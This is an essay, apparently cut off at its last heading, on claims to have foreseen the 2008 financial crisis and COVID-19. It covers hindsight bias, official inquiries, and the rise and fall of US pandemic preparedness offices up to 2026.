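Keen's forecast was for Australia, where he thought in December 2006 that a recession might already have begun. Bezemer treated this as confirmed because official forecasters in early 2009 expected the Australian economy to shrink that year, but it grew. Keen also lost a bet on Australian house prices, and as a result walked more than 200 kilometres from Canberra to Mount Kosciuszko in 2010.

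Keen also disagrees with Bezemer about what the twelve had in common. In *Predicting the ‘Global Financial Crisis’*, he counts only himself and Godley as having used mathematical models, and puts five of the others in the neoclassical mainstream. Harrison relied on an 18-year cycle in land prices. Most of them shared a worry about debt, but people with the same worry can all be wrong together. If ten commentators believe that heavy borrowing always ends in a crash, all ten will be right when one comes. To show that the accounting view works, Bezemer would have had to find everyone who held it and count their false alarms too.

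The accounting view also misses some risks. The Institute for New Economic Thinking points out that European and American banks had lent each other enormous sums, which hardly showed up in the trade balance between the two continents. If a German bank borrows $100 billion from American investors and uses it to buy American mortgage securities, the two flows cancel out and the national balances look unchanged. But the bank can still fail if the investors ask for their money back, which is roughly how the crisis spread to Europe.

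The economist Gunther Tichy looked at a much wider range of warnings in *War die Finanzkrise vorhersehbar?* (2010) and found almost a hundred analyses that had warned about a particular weakness, such as a housing bubble, new financial products or poor regulation. Most observers predicted a recession, but by his count nobody predicted a worldwide crisis. Sørensen came close when he wrote in his master's thesis that the end of the housing boom would have "a severe impact on the world economy", but he predicted only that it "may even result in a recession". In *Zur Prognostizierbarkeit von Krisen* (2020), Tichy concludes that experts usually spot the separate weaknesses before a crisis but miss how they will combine.

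Most of the twelve deserve credit for foreseeing a recession caused by housing and debt when official forecasters did not, and governments could have tightened lending rules based on that warning alone. But few of them foresaw the banking collapse that made the recession so severe, so it is an exaggeration to say that economists ignored a group who had understood the whole crisis.

### Sumner's argument that nobody could have announced the crash

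The American economist Scott Sumner thinks it is unreasonable to expect economists to forecast a crash. In *The crybabies who blamed economists for not predicting the financial crisis*, a 2017 post on his blog The Money Illusion, he imagines economists travelling back from October 2008 to April 2008 to warn that Lehman will fail in the autumn. If nobody believes them, nothing changes. If everyone believes them, investors all try to sell at once and the crash comes in April. People would then complain that nobody had warned them in October 2007. Those who wanted time to sell their shares overlook the fact that someone would have had to buy them.

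This is a good argument against expecting a dated forecast that the whole profession endorses, but it works less well against a warning that the system could not withstand a shock. A safety inspector who reports that a theatre has too few exits does not need to know when a fire will start, and the owner can add exits without starting a fire. Rajan's 2005 speech was a warning of this kind. If regulators had responded by making banks hold more capital, the banks would have been safer whenever the shock came.

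Sumner partly accepts this. In his view, "a better argument" is that economists failed to warn the public about policies that encouraged excessive lending. He says he warned people he met about those policies, although he completely failed to forecast the crisis. But he doubts more warnings would have helped, because people rarely listen to economists about policy.

Bringing a crash forward could also do some good if it came early enough. American mortgage debt grew faster than the economy for years before 2006, so a panic in 2003 would have hit households that owed less. By April 2008, it was too late to gain this benefit.

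But warnings of fragility are easy to make and hard to disprove. Like letters accusing banks of misconduct, they reach regulators in large numbers. "Almost always, one of them will be right," Rajan told Walker. "But there are 15 of them." A regulator who acted on all 15 would be tightening the rules constantly. The best way to choose between them is probably to check the mechanism each one describes. In 2006 a regulator could have found out whether investment banks were funding mortgage securities with overnight loans, but could not have checked a prediction of when the crisis would begin.

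A warning that is partly right may do harm. In a comment on Sumner's post, Kevin Erdmann argues that economists had expected a fall in housing for so long that, when it came, they saw it as a return to normal. He says people missed signs that the economy needed help because they thought the pain was overdue.

### Predicting a pandemic and recognising one

Predicting that a pandemic would eventually come was fairly safe, since influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Identifying a particular outbreak as a pandemic was harder because it meant judging an unfamiliar virus within weeks, from a small number of cases. Anthony Fauci, who in 2017 had predicted a surprise outbreak, told an interviewer on 21 January 2020 that the new virus was not a major threat to Americans, though he said officials had to take it seriously.

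Other experts were more dismissive. KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late* quotes some of them. On 24 January William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, called the risk "trivial" and said Americans should worry more about influenza. On 2 March the vaccine scientist Paul Offit said he could not imagine the coronavirus doing even a tenth of the damage that influenza does in the United States each year. Influenza kills up to 61,000 Americans a year, and a tenth of that is about 6,000. COVID-19 killed about 350,000 in 2020.

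They had reasons for underestimating the virus. People with SARS or MERS became infectious only after they felt ill, so hospitals could isolate them in time. Bird flu, Ebola and Zika had all caused alarm without becoming disasters in the United States. Lawrence Gostin of Georgetown University, who also underestimated the virus at first, said there had been "a lot of fire alarms with no fire". Céline Gounder, who advised Joe Biden on the pandemic, said experts were afraid of seeming alarmist. Fauci still thought it had been reasonable in January to expect something like SARS.

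But some experts judged the danger better with much the same information. In 2018 Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins led a project on what makes a virus capable of causing a pandemic, which highlighted certain RNA viruses that spread through the air. He began blogging about the new virus on 20 January 2020 and thought it was clear that nobody could contain it. Adalja has an especially strong claim to foresight, because he had written down what to look for before the outbreak and then recognised it. Daniel Lucey, an infectious disease specialist at Georgetown, called the outbreak "Disease X" on 7 January. He later emailed a warning to journalists, doctors and officials, and "just got silence". Some people in the effective altruism movement also recognised the danger early.

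These examples show that experts with experience in infectious diseases could still be wrong. KFF Health News picked the examples after the event, so they cannot show what share of experts were wrong.

Experts also misjudged which countries would cope. In October 2019, the month it held the Event 201 exercise, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security helped publish the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how prepared they were for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, Britain came second, and New Zealand came 35th. President Trump showed the ranking at a press conference in February 2020. The United States and Britain then had more deaths per person than many other rich countries, while New Zealand kept the virus out almost entirely until it had vaccinated most adults.

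The index mostly measured things a country had, such as laboratories, plans and laws, and could not measure how well its leaders would use them. The centre also warned that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only about 40. Still, it ranked the wrong countries highest, even though it had chosen the right kind of virus for its exercise.

### How to settle such disputes

People usually argue about who foresaw a crisis by searching through old articles. Fabius Maximus' *Looking back at claims to have predicted the Great Recession* (2014) objected that Bezemer, in a newspaper-style summary, had cited work by Keen that appeared after the crash. Keen replied, in Fabius Maximus' *More debate about who predicted the Great Recession, and lessons learned* (2014), that academic journals take a long time to publish. Bezemer's full study does quote Keen from 2006. A public register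 of forecasts, kept before the crash, would have settled the matter quickly.

It would also expose the people who missed a crisis. Baker (2006) complained that no one on a well-known panel of 50 forecasters had foreseen the 2001 recession, and that nobody ever held them accountable.

A register works best if forecasters give probabilities, because anyone can then score them. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a recession begins in one year out of ten. A pessimist who gives a 60 percent chance every year scores 0.36 in each quiet year and 0.16 in the recession year, an average of 0.34. Someone who says 10 percent every year averages 0.09. A forecaster who says 5 percent in the quiet years and 60 percent in the recession year averages about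 0.02. Forecasters therefore get better scores by seeing the recession coming, but not by predicting one every year.

Some forecasters came close to foreseeing the financial crisis before 2008. In *On Turning Bearish*, Calculated Risk (2007) thought a recession that year was slightly more likely than a "coin flip" and was very confident that housing would get worse. The recession began in December 2007, so the forecast was right by one month. Scoring people on several dates would be fairer when the margin is this small.

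A register could also cover mechanisms. In 2006 it might have included the questions of whether one of the five big investment banks would fail by the end of 2008, and whether the government would have to rescue a large bank if house prices fell by 20 percent. Economists could answer the second question without saying when prices would fall, which avoids Sumner's objection. In January 2020 it could have included the question of whether confirmed infections outside China would reach 100,000 by the end of March.

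Skill at predicting severe crises is hard to judge, mainly because they are too rare for anyone to build a long record. Forecasters would need to prove themselves on smaller events, such as single bank failures and local outbreaks, but someone who predicts those well might still miss a catastrophe.

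## Why "nobody could have foreseen it" persists

Even people with excellent forecasting records gain little influence from a correct warning if others believe that nobody could have foreseen the crisis. Alan Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that people are "not smart enough" to see such events far in advance. In March 2020 Donald Trump said that "nobody knew" a pandemic was coming. Most official verdicts on the two crises contradicted both men, but dealt mainly with what had gone wrong and less with who had been right.

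### What Greenspan told Congress

Greenspan had been retired for almost three years when he appeared before a House committee on 23 October 2008, five weeks after Lehman failed. The committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, asked whether he had been wrong to trust markets to regulate themselves. "Partially," Greenspan replied, according to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress. He had assumed that banks would protect their own shareholders, and he said he had found "a flaw" in his view of how the world works.

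But Greenspan did not accept that he should have seen the crisis coming. Waxman pointed out that the Federal Reserve had a research staff of 450 and that there had been "a long list of warning signs". Greenspan later replied that many people had raised concerns, but "half the time they are wrong". He thought that if the Fed's economists, some of the best in the world, had missed the danger, probably no one could have seen it. His argument assumes that the most expert team is the most likely to notice a danger, which is doubtful if its members share blind spots.

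Committee members reminded Greenspan that Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, had warned him in 2000 about abusive lending to subprime borrowers. Greenspan said he had expected a subcommittee to propose action if the problem was serious enough, and it never did. John Tierney, a Democrat, pointed out that a 1994 law had ordered the Fed to prohibit abusive mortgage lending. He said the rules the Fed adopted in 2001 left about 99 percent of subprime mortgages untouched.

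The other warning came from the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. In 1994 it reported that the sudden failure of a large derivatives dealer could endanger the whole financial system and lead to a taxpayer-funded bailout. Greenspan called that risk "negligible" at the time. In 2008, with the government already rescuing AIG, he still said the auditors had been "mistaken", because most derivatives in 1994 were tied to interest rates and currencies, and those were still working well. He was right that the contracts that ruined AIG barely existed in 1994. But the auditors had described how one failure could spread and who would pay for it, and hardly anyone would deserve credit for a warning if they had to name the exact product 14 years ahead.

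Greenspan had a strong interest in the answer, since he had been the most influential opponent of regulating derivatives. He also wanted some credit for foresight. In his written statement (Greenspan 2008, *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan*), he recalled warning in 2005 that investors were underpricing risk, then said the crisis was "much broader than anything I could have imagined". John Snow, a former treasury secretary, told the same hearing that he had repeatedly asked Congress for a stronger regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Snow had a good case, because the government had just taken over both companies, but his argument also shifted blame from the Treasury to Congress.

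### The bank executives and Trump

The heads of Wall Street's most troubled firms similarly told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that their firms had been sound and would not have needed rescuing if the markets had not gone crazy, according to KUNC's *The Crisis Reports* (2011). Three Republican commissioners, who doubted that anyone could have foreseen the crisis, found this defence "highly unpersuasive" and thought each firm had been insolvent or nearly so.

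Trump began calling the pandemic unforeseen within weeks of it reaching the United States. KVIA's *Trump says the pandemic crisis was ‘unforeseen’* quotes him saying on 6 March 2020 that it "came out of nowhere", and on 14 March that nobody had expected it. On 19 March, when a reporter asked about shortages of tests and medical supplies, he said, "Nobody knew there'd be a pandemic or an epidemic of this proportion."

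*Contrary to Trump's Claim, A Pandemic Was Widely Expected at Some Point* (2020) lists several official warnings. In January 2017 Obama's staff took Trump's senior aides through a pandemic scenario. In 2018 Luciana Borio, who worked on medical preparedness at Trump's National Security Council, asked whether the country was ready for pandemic influenza and said, "I fear the answer is no." The intelligence agencies warned in 2019 that a large outbreak could cause "massive rates of death and disability."

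On 17 March, two days before he said that nobody knew, Trump said, "I felt it was a pandemic long before it was called a pandemic," according to *Trump’s Statements About the Coronavirus* (2020). When an interviewer asked him in January whether there were worries about a pandemic, he had replied, "No. Not at all," according to PolitiFact's *Trump says he always felt coronavirus was pandemic*. His two claims in March contradict each other, but both made him look better.

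### How ignorance can be useful

People usually blame an official for a disaster only if a careful person in the same job would have seen it coming. An official who says that nobody saw it coming therefore defends all their colleagues too, and few of them have reason to object. People who gave correct warnings weaken this defence, because they did see it coming. The easiest response is to treat them as lucky, as Greenspan did when he said that such people are wrong half the time.

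Davies and McGoey (2012) argue in *Rationalities of ignorance* that ignorance gave people in finance "an institutional alibi" after 2008. In openDemocracy's *The power of ignorance and the problem of abundance*, the sociologist Linsey McGoey describes three uses of ignorance. During the boom, traders could keep making money as long as nobody discussed the risks. When the banks were failing, nobody knew how much they owed one another, so governments were afraid not to rescue them. Afterwards, people who had profited could say the risks had been impossible to detect.

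Some evidence suggests that many people who said nobody could have foreseen the financial crisis were sincere. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied the home purchases of 400 managers who worked with mortgage securities. If these managers had known that a crash was coming, they should have sold their houses or put off buying. They generally did neither, and some bought larger or second homes near the peak. Sincere ignorance would still have been useful to them, because a manager who has never looked into a risk can honestly say later that he didn't know about it.

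### Hindsight bias

The public tends to make the opposite mistake, known as hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

In Fischhoff's first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. He assigned them at random to five groups. One group read only the description. The other four also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had actually happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them read something false. The table shows the average estimates, in percent, from one version of the experiment with 20 students in each group.

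| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told this outcome was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff ran six versions with four outcomes each, and in all 24 comparisons students thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. This belief also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students told of a British victory gave a lot of weight to the British officers learning caution after early defeats, while those told of a Gurkha victory thought it fairly unimportant.

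In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known. In a third, students overestimated what other people had known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful repeat of the second experiment with 890 people in 2021, and failed replications in 2024 and 2025. Many other studies have found hindsight bias, so it is probably real, though its size seems to vary.

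Hindsight bias makes a correct warning look ordinary, so the person who gave it gets less credit. Suppose that in 2006 most people would have put the chance of a banking crisis at 10 percent, and a warner put it at 50 percent. If after the crash most people remember having thought 25 percent, the warner's estimate seems to have been 25 points higher than theirs instead of 40. If they also overestimate what everyone else knew, the warner seems to have repeated common knowledge.

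People who accept officials' claim that nobody could have foreseen a disaster will think the person who warned of it was lucky. Hindsight bias harms the warner differently, by leading people to believe that everyone knew, so that the warning seems unremarkable. The bias may also encourage officials to deny that the disaster was foreseeable, because they have more reason to do so if the public thinks it was obvious.

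Even people who rebut the claim that nobody could have foreseen a crisis can make individual warners look less remarkable. In a KFF Health News fact-check of Trump's claims, Joshua Sharfstein of Johns Hopkins said that "many people saw this coming", though not exactly when. He was right, since it was fairly easy to predict that a pandemic would happen at some point, but his statement does not distinguish someone like Amesh Adalja, who recognised the danger of this particular virus in January 2020.

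### What the official verdicts said

When Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics in November 2008, she asked why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. In June 2009 the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, invited 33 people to discuss her question. They included senior figures from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, but none of the twelve forecasters on Dirk Bezemer's list.

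The British Academy's letter to the Queen, Besley and Hennessy (2009), *The Global Financial Crisis*, said that many people foresaw the crisis but nobody foresaw its exact form, timing and ferocity. It credited the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England with repeated warnings, but named no individual who had given one. Its main explanation was "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". If the failure was collective, no individual has to explain why they ignored a warning. Tim Besley was on the Bank of England's interest rate committee when the forum that led to the letter met.

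Geoffrey Hodgson and several other economists were dissatisfied. Their *Letter to the Queen* (2009) blamed economists' narrow mathematical training, which the Academy had not mentioned. Federal Union's *Letter to Her Majesty The Queen* (2009) replied that people had predicted the crisis. But the excuse was still in use in 2012, when the Queen visited the Bank of England and one of its economists told her that financial crises were like earthquakes and influenza pandemics, rare and hard to predict.

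In January 2011, the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, six members appointed by Democrats, concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that financiers and officials had "ignored warnings", as quoted in KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes* (2011). The chairman, Phil Angelides, said that if people accepted "the refrain that no one could have seen this coming", the crisis would happen again (NACS's *Financial Crisis Was Avoidable*). The majority also described the warnings that Raghuram Rajan gave in a speech at Jackson Hole and that Richard Bowen gave in complaints at Citigroup.

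The four Republican appointees refused to sign, and three of them wrote a joint dissent that blamed many interacting causes. One of the three, Keith Hennessey, told NPR that nobody had foreseen the crisis and that he was not sure anyone could have. He said he had found it very difficult to separate what people could have foreseen from what they could not. Fischhoff's results suggest that he was right to be careful, because commissioners also know the outcome. Documents written before a crisis, such as the 1994 audit report, are better evidence than anyone's memory.

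Peter Wallison dissented alone. According to the R Street Institute (2018), he put most of the blame on government intervention, especially policies that encouraged risky home loans. In 1999 he had predicted that taxpayers would have to bail out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac if they failed. Brooksley Born, who had warned about derivatives, signed the majority report, which blamed the lack of derivatives regulation among other things. Both commissioners had given correct warnings, and each found that the crisis confirmed their own. A reader could accept either report and dismiss the other as partisan, so neither did much to settle who deserved credit.

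Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 produced a single set of conclusions because its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, wrote them alone. In her first report, in July 2024, she found that a coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable and that Britain had prepared for the wrong disease, influenza. Officials had rehearsed for an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2016, but they did not act on all the lessons. In her second report, in November 2025, Hallett judged the government's early decisions "too little, too late". She cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

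Hallett's reports drew on evidence from scientists who had worried about new viruses for years, but her recommendations were about improving the system, such as having ministers bring in outside experts to challenge official advice. That might help people who give warnings in the future be heard, but it does nothing for the reputations of those who had already been right.

### The fair version of the denial

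Officials have a better defence than "nobody knew", which is that knowing a disaster is possible is not the same as forecasting it, and governments can't afford to prepare fully for every possible disaster. In a 2012 report, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, called a future pandemic "virtually certain" but said that its timing and severity were not. It also discussed nuclear proliferation, conflict in the Middle East, water shortages and climate change in the report.

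Suppose a government faces 20 possible disasters, each with a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, and has enough money to prepare for five of them. The chance that at least one of the other 15 happens within ten years is about 95 percent. When one does, someone will have warned of it, and the public will ask why the government did nothing, even though the government may have chosen sensibly which five to prepare for.

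This defence is weaker when a precaution protects against many different dangers. In 2010 Greenspan himself recommended that financial firms hold more capital, to strengthen the system against "inherently unforeseeable shocks", according to PBS's *Greenspan Defends Fed's Role in Run-Up to Crisis*. Years before the crisis, the Bank for International Settlements had argued for building up capital in good times, and regulators could have required this without a forecast. A shortage of money also doesn't explain why the Fed used its power over abusive mortgages so little.

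The defence is also weaker once a threat has appeared, because officials no longer have to choose among 20 distant possibilities. When Trump answered a question about tests in mid-March, the virus had been spreading for more than two months. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied that experts had called it a potential global threat almost two months earlier and a likely pandemic one month earlier.

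### How to tell whether an inquiry helps a warner

An official inquiry might improve a warner's standing by establishing that the event was foreseeable and that the warner foresaw it. Researchers could test this by taking a list of warners made before an inquiry reported, such as Bezemer's from 2009, adding people he left out, such as Rajan, and noting which of them the report names. They could then compare how often journalists quoted each person, economists cited them and governments appointed them in the two years before and after the report was published.

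Inquiries tend to name people who are already becoming famous, which makes it hard to measure how much an inquiry adds to their reputation. Rajan published a successful book the year before the American commission reported, so his reputation would probably have grown anyway. An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could give readers the same account of a warning, then show a randomly chosen group an inquiry's finding that the crisis was avoidable and show the rest an official's claim that nobody could have foreseen it. They could then ask how much each reader would trust the warner's next forecast.

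Being trusted in a survey is not the same as getting a job or a role in making policy. The commission took Bowen's testimony in public and used it in its report, which is about as much recognition as an inquiry can give, but he did not return to a senior post in banking.

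## How long do preparedness offices last after a crisis?

Inquiries into the two crises mostly recommended better preparation, which many warners had already wanted. If an office or programme that a warner wanted survives, the warner has some lasting influence, even without a post or public credit. In the United States, few pandemic preparations have lasted long. Since 1998 the White House has opened or reopened a unit for epidemics and biological attacks five times, and each time a later president closed it, merged it or let it empty. Public health experts call this pattern "panic and neglect" because money and attention rise sharply after an outbreak and then fall.

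### Five White House units since 1998

Most of these units belonged to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and security policy. Kenneth Bernard held the first such post under Bill Clinton, who worried about germ weapons partly because of a novel by Richard Preston. *Dems Misconstrue Trump Budget Remarks* (2020) reports that, by Bernard's count, administrations had downgraded preparedness work three times by 2018. The table also includes changes since then.

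| Unit | Opened | After | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSC health security post | 1998 | Spread of HIV, fear of bioterrorism | Bush abolished it in 2001 |
| NSC biodefence team | 2002 | 11 September and the anthrax letters | Obama divided its work between two teams in 2009 |
| NSC directorate for global health security | Autumn 2016 | Ebola in West Africa | The Trump administration merged it with other units in May 2018 |
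| The same directorate, restored | January 2021 | COVID-19 | Its head resigned in July 2025 |
| Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | 2023 | COVID-19 | Its last staff left by the end of June 2025 |

Administrations of both parties closed preparedness units, each time within about 18 months of taking the White House from the other party. Bush abolished Bernard's post months before the anthrax letters.

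### The dispute over 2018

The 2016 directorate was a response to the Ebola epidemic, which killed about 11,000 people. *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how slowly the Obama administration reacted in 2014. Obama appointed Ron Klain to coordinate the response only in October, months after the epidemic had got out of control. The directorate was meant to put a senior official in charge from the start of the next epidemic. Its first head was Beth Cameron, whom Just Security calls its architect. Tim Ziemer, a retired admiral who had run the American malaria programme, took over in April 2017.

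In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's new national security adviser, merged the directorate into a larger one. Ziemer left and Bolton did not replace him. That same week the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported an Ebola outbreak.

When COVID-19 arrived, Democrats said that Trump had disbanded his pandemic team. Tim Morrison rejected the charge in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* (2020). He wrote that Bolton had merged three units with overlapping work (arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health) into one directorate, which Morrison led for a year. He argued that the NSC's staff had quadrupled to nearly 400 and needed to shrink. He also said that the disease experts had stayed, and had gone on to write a national biodefence strategy and coordinate help against Ebola in Congo.

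The two sides mostly disagree about what to call the change. "Disbanded" was an exaggeration, since many of Ziemer's staff stayed, including Luciana Borio, who gave her warning about pandemic influenza that year. But "moved" left out the loss of a senior White House official whose only job was epidemics. Government Executive's *Ebola Returns Just as the White House Loses Its Top Biodefense Expert* (2018) reports that Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins praised Andrea Hall, who took over, but pointed out that her team now had to worry about North Korea and Iran as well. Klain expected epidemics to come second to weapons.

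It is hard to say whether losing the office made the COVID-19 pandemic worse. Anthony Fauci told Congress in March 2020 that he would not necessarily call the merger a mistake, though it "would be nice if the office was still there". One of the worst early failures was a faulty test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A senior White House official might have noticed the problem sooner but could not have fixed the test.

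### The office Congress created in 2022

Joe Biden restored the directorate in January 2021 and brought Cameron back to run it. Congress then tried to create a more permanent office through the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law on 29 December 2022 and set up the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy inside the White House. STAT News' *Pandemic response gets a permanent new home at the White House* (2023) suggested that the era of temporary public health "czars" might be over.

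The law gave the office a broad role but little protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* section, the director is the president's main adviser on pandemics, sits on the NSC and must report to Congress every two years. The director may hire up to 25 people, but the law sets no minimum staff size and no deadline for the president to appoint a director. It also provided no money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act*, so the office depended on later budgets.

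Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general, became the office's first director on 7 August 2023, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*. The office took over the work of the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox, helped manage outbreaks of bird flu, and wrote a playbook for future outbreaks. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that its staff peaked at 15 in 2024, while Nikki Romanik, the office's former deputy director, gives a figure of more than 20 in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. The difference may come from how people on loan from other agencies were counted.

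Borrowing staff from other agencies made the pandemic office easy to empty. According to TIME, it had 18 staff in January 2025, 14 of them career officials on temporary assignments. Several returned to their agencies when Biden left, and the two political appointees, Friedrichs and Romanik, resigned as usual. Trump inherited six people. On 11 March 2025, five years after the WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic, the office had no director and at most six staff. By the end of June it had no staff. The borrowed staff didn't need to be dismissed, so there was much less to sue over than at the consumer bureau, where the union could fight dismissals in court.

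The restored NSC directorate shrank at the same time. Former officials told the Washington Post that by the end of Biden's term as many as 30 people at the White House had worked on biological threats (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, 2026). At times after Trump returned, nobody there worked only on biosecurity, the effort to prevent or limit natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert whom Trump had appointed to lead the directorate, resigned in July 2025.

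An Ebola outbreak in Congo led the administration to revive the office in early July 2026, when it put Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department, in charge. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola epidemic, returned to the NSC. Former officials praised both women, but one told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026) reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration on 30 November. If she gives up the pandemic post and nobody replaces her, the office will be empty again.

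Defenders of the administration make much the same argument that Morrison made in 2020. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) points out that a separate office had split pandemics from the rest of biodefence, and that Trump moved its functions into the NSC. But the Atlantic Council also thinks the cuts left too few people to do the work, and wants the NSC to hire more. That makes the argument weaker than it was for the 2018 change, when most of the experts moved with their duties.

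Some work has stalled without these offices. Trump ordered a new version of a policy meant to make sellers of genetic material check that buyers are not trying to build a dangerous pathogen. The new version was due by August 2025, and a year later officials had not finished it.

### Programmes and money that ended

PREDICT, a programme to find dangerous animal viruses before they infected people, ended just before the pandemic. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) started it in 2009 and spent about $200 million on it over ten years. Its teams sampled bats, rodents and monkeys in some 30 countries, found around 1,000 new viruses and trained local laboratory staff. Funding for fieldwork ran out in September 2019. USAID said the programme had reached its planned end. It paid for a short extension in 2020 to help with COVID-19.

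PREDICT is a poor example of neglect, because there were good reasons to doubt it. Its ten years of sampling did not identify the virus that caused COVID-19, and Peter Daszak's EcoHealth Alliance was one of its main partners. USAID began a similar project worth $125 million in 2021, but dropped it in 2023 after scientists and officials warned that collecting unknown viruses could start an outbreak. Trump closed USAID in 2025.

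The Biden administration's 2021 plan is a clearer case. That September the president's science adviser, Eric Lander, proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years and compared the plan's ambition to the Apollo moon landings. The largest share, about $24 billion, was for vaccines, to make it possible to design, test and approve one within about 100 days of identifying a new threat. The White House wanted at least $15 billion to start. The House of Representatives passed a bill with about $10 billion for public health and pandemic preparedness together, but the Senate did not pass it. Biden then asked for $88 billion over five years, but Congress did not create that fund either. Agencies got smaller sums through their regular annual budgets.

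COVID-19 was still killing more than 1,000 Americans a day when Lander presented the plan, so Congress lost interest well before the danger had passed. The government's Public Health Emergency Fund, which is meant to let officials act before Congress approves money, held only $56,500 in July 2023.

In 2025 the government began to undo earlier investments. In May the health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million for vaccines against bird flu and other flu strains that could cause a pandemic. In August it wound down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna and Pfizer had used against COVID-19. Kennedy said these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections, a judgement most vaccine researchers reject.

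Trump also withdrew the United States from the World Health Organization. He started the withdrawal in 2020, Biden reversed it on his first day in office, and Trump ordered it again on the first day of his second term. It took effect on 22 January 2026.

Federal spending on biological threats has fallen more slowly than the White House staff. It peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in 2025, according to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, though the administration has proposed further cuts. Bank capital rules have also loosened but remain in place.

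### Why the gains fade

Voters give presidents little reason to keep preparing for disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each American county with the county's vote for the president's party in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county over time, so lasting differences between counties could not explain their results. The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose, but not where preparedness spending rose. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

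The $15 figure is rough because a few enormous disasters cause much of the damage. Preparedness spending was also much smaller than relief spending, so many voters may not have known about it. Two other political scientists, Sean Gailmard and John Patty, have argued that even well-informed voters might refuse to reward prevention, because they can't easily tell a useful project from a favour to a politician's friends. The study behind the $15 figure covered disasters such as storms and floods, not epidemics. But an epidemic that never happens is even harder to see than a flood that a wall holds back, so politicians probably have no more incentive to prepare for epidemics than for floods.

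Short presidential terms make this worse. If a severe pandemic has a 3 percent chance of starting in any year, the chance that one starts during a four-year term is about 11 percent. A president who lets the pandemic office empty out can use its money and staff for something else immediately, and would probably finish the term before a pandemic started.

Disasters sometimes lead to lasting change. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, sudden disasters that put a neglected problem on the political agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for research and safer buildings. No comparable group pressed for action after hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief. Birkland concluded that a disaster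 changes policy mainly when people with a proposal are ready to use the attention it brings. Warren was in that position when the financial crisis came.

Public health had plenty of such people in 2020, and the 2022 law drew on ideas from 35 senators. But COVID-19 was an unusual focusing event because it lasted for years. By the time Congress considered what to build, much of the public was tired of the subject, and some people were angry at the experts. Pandemic preparedness had also become associated with one party, which gave the other a reason to stop preparing.

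New presidents also distrust units that their opponents created. CSIS thought the 2018 merger happened partly because memories of Ebola had faded, but also because Bolton wanted more control of the NSC and a break with Obama's legacy. Distrust fits the timing of the closures better than forgetting does, since Trump emptied the pandemic office only two years after the COVID-19 emergency ended.

### What has lasted

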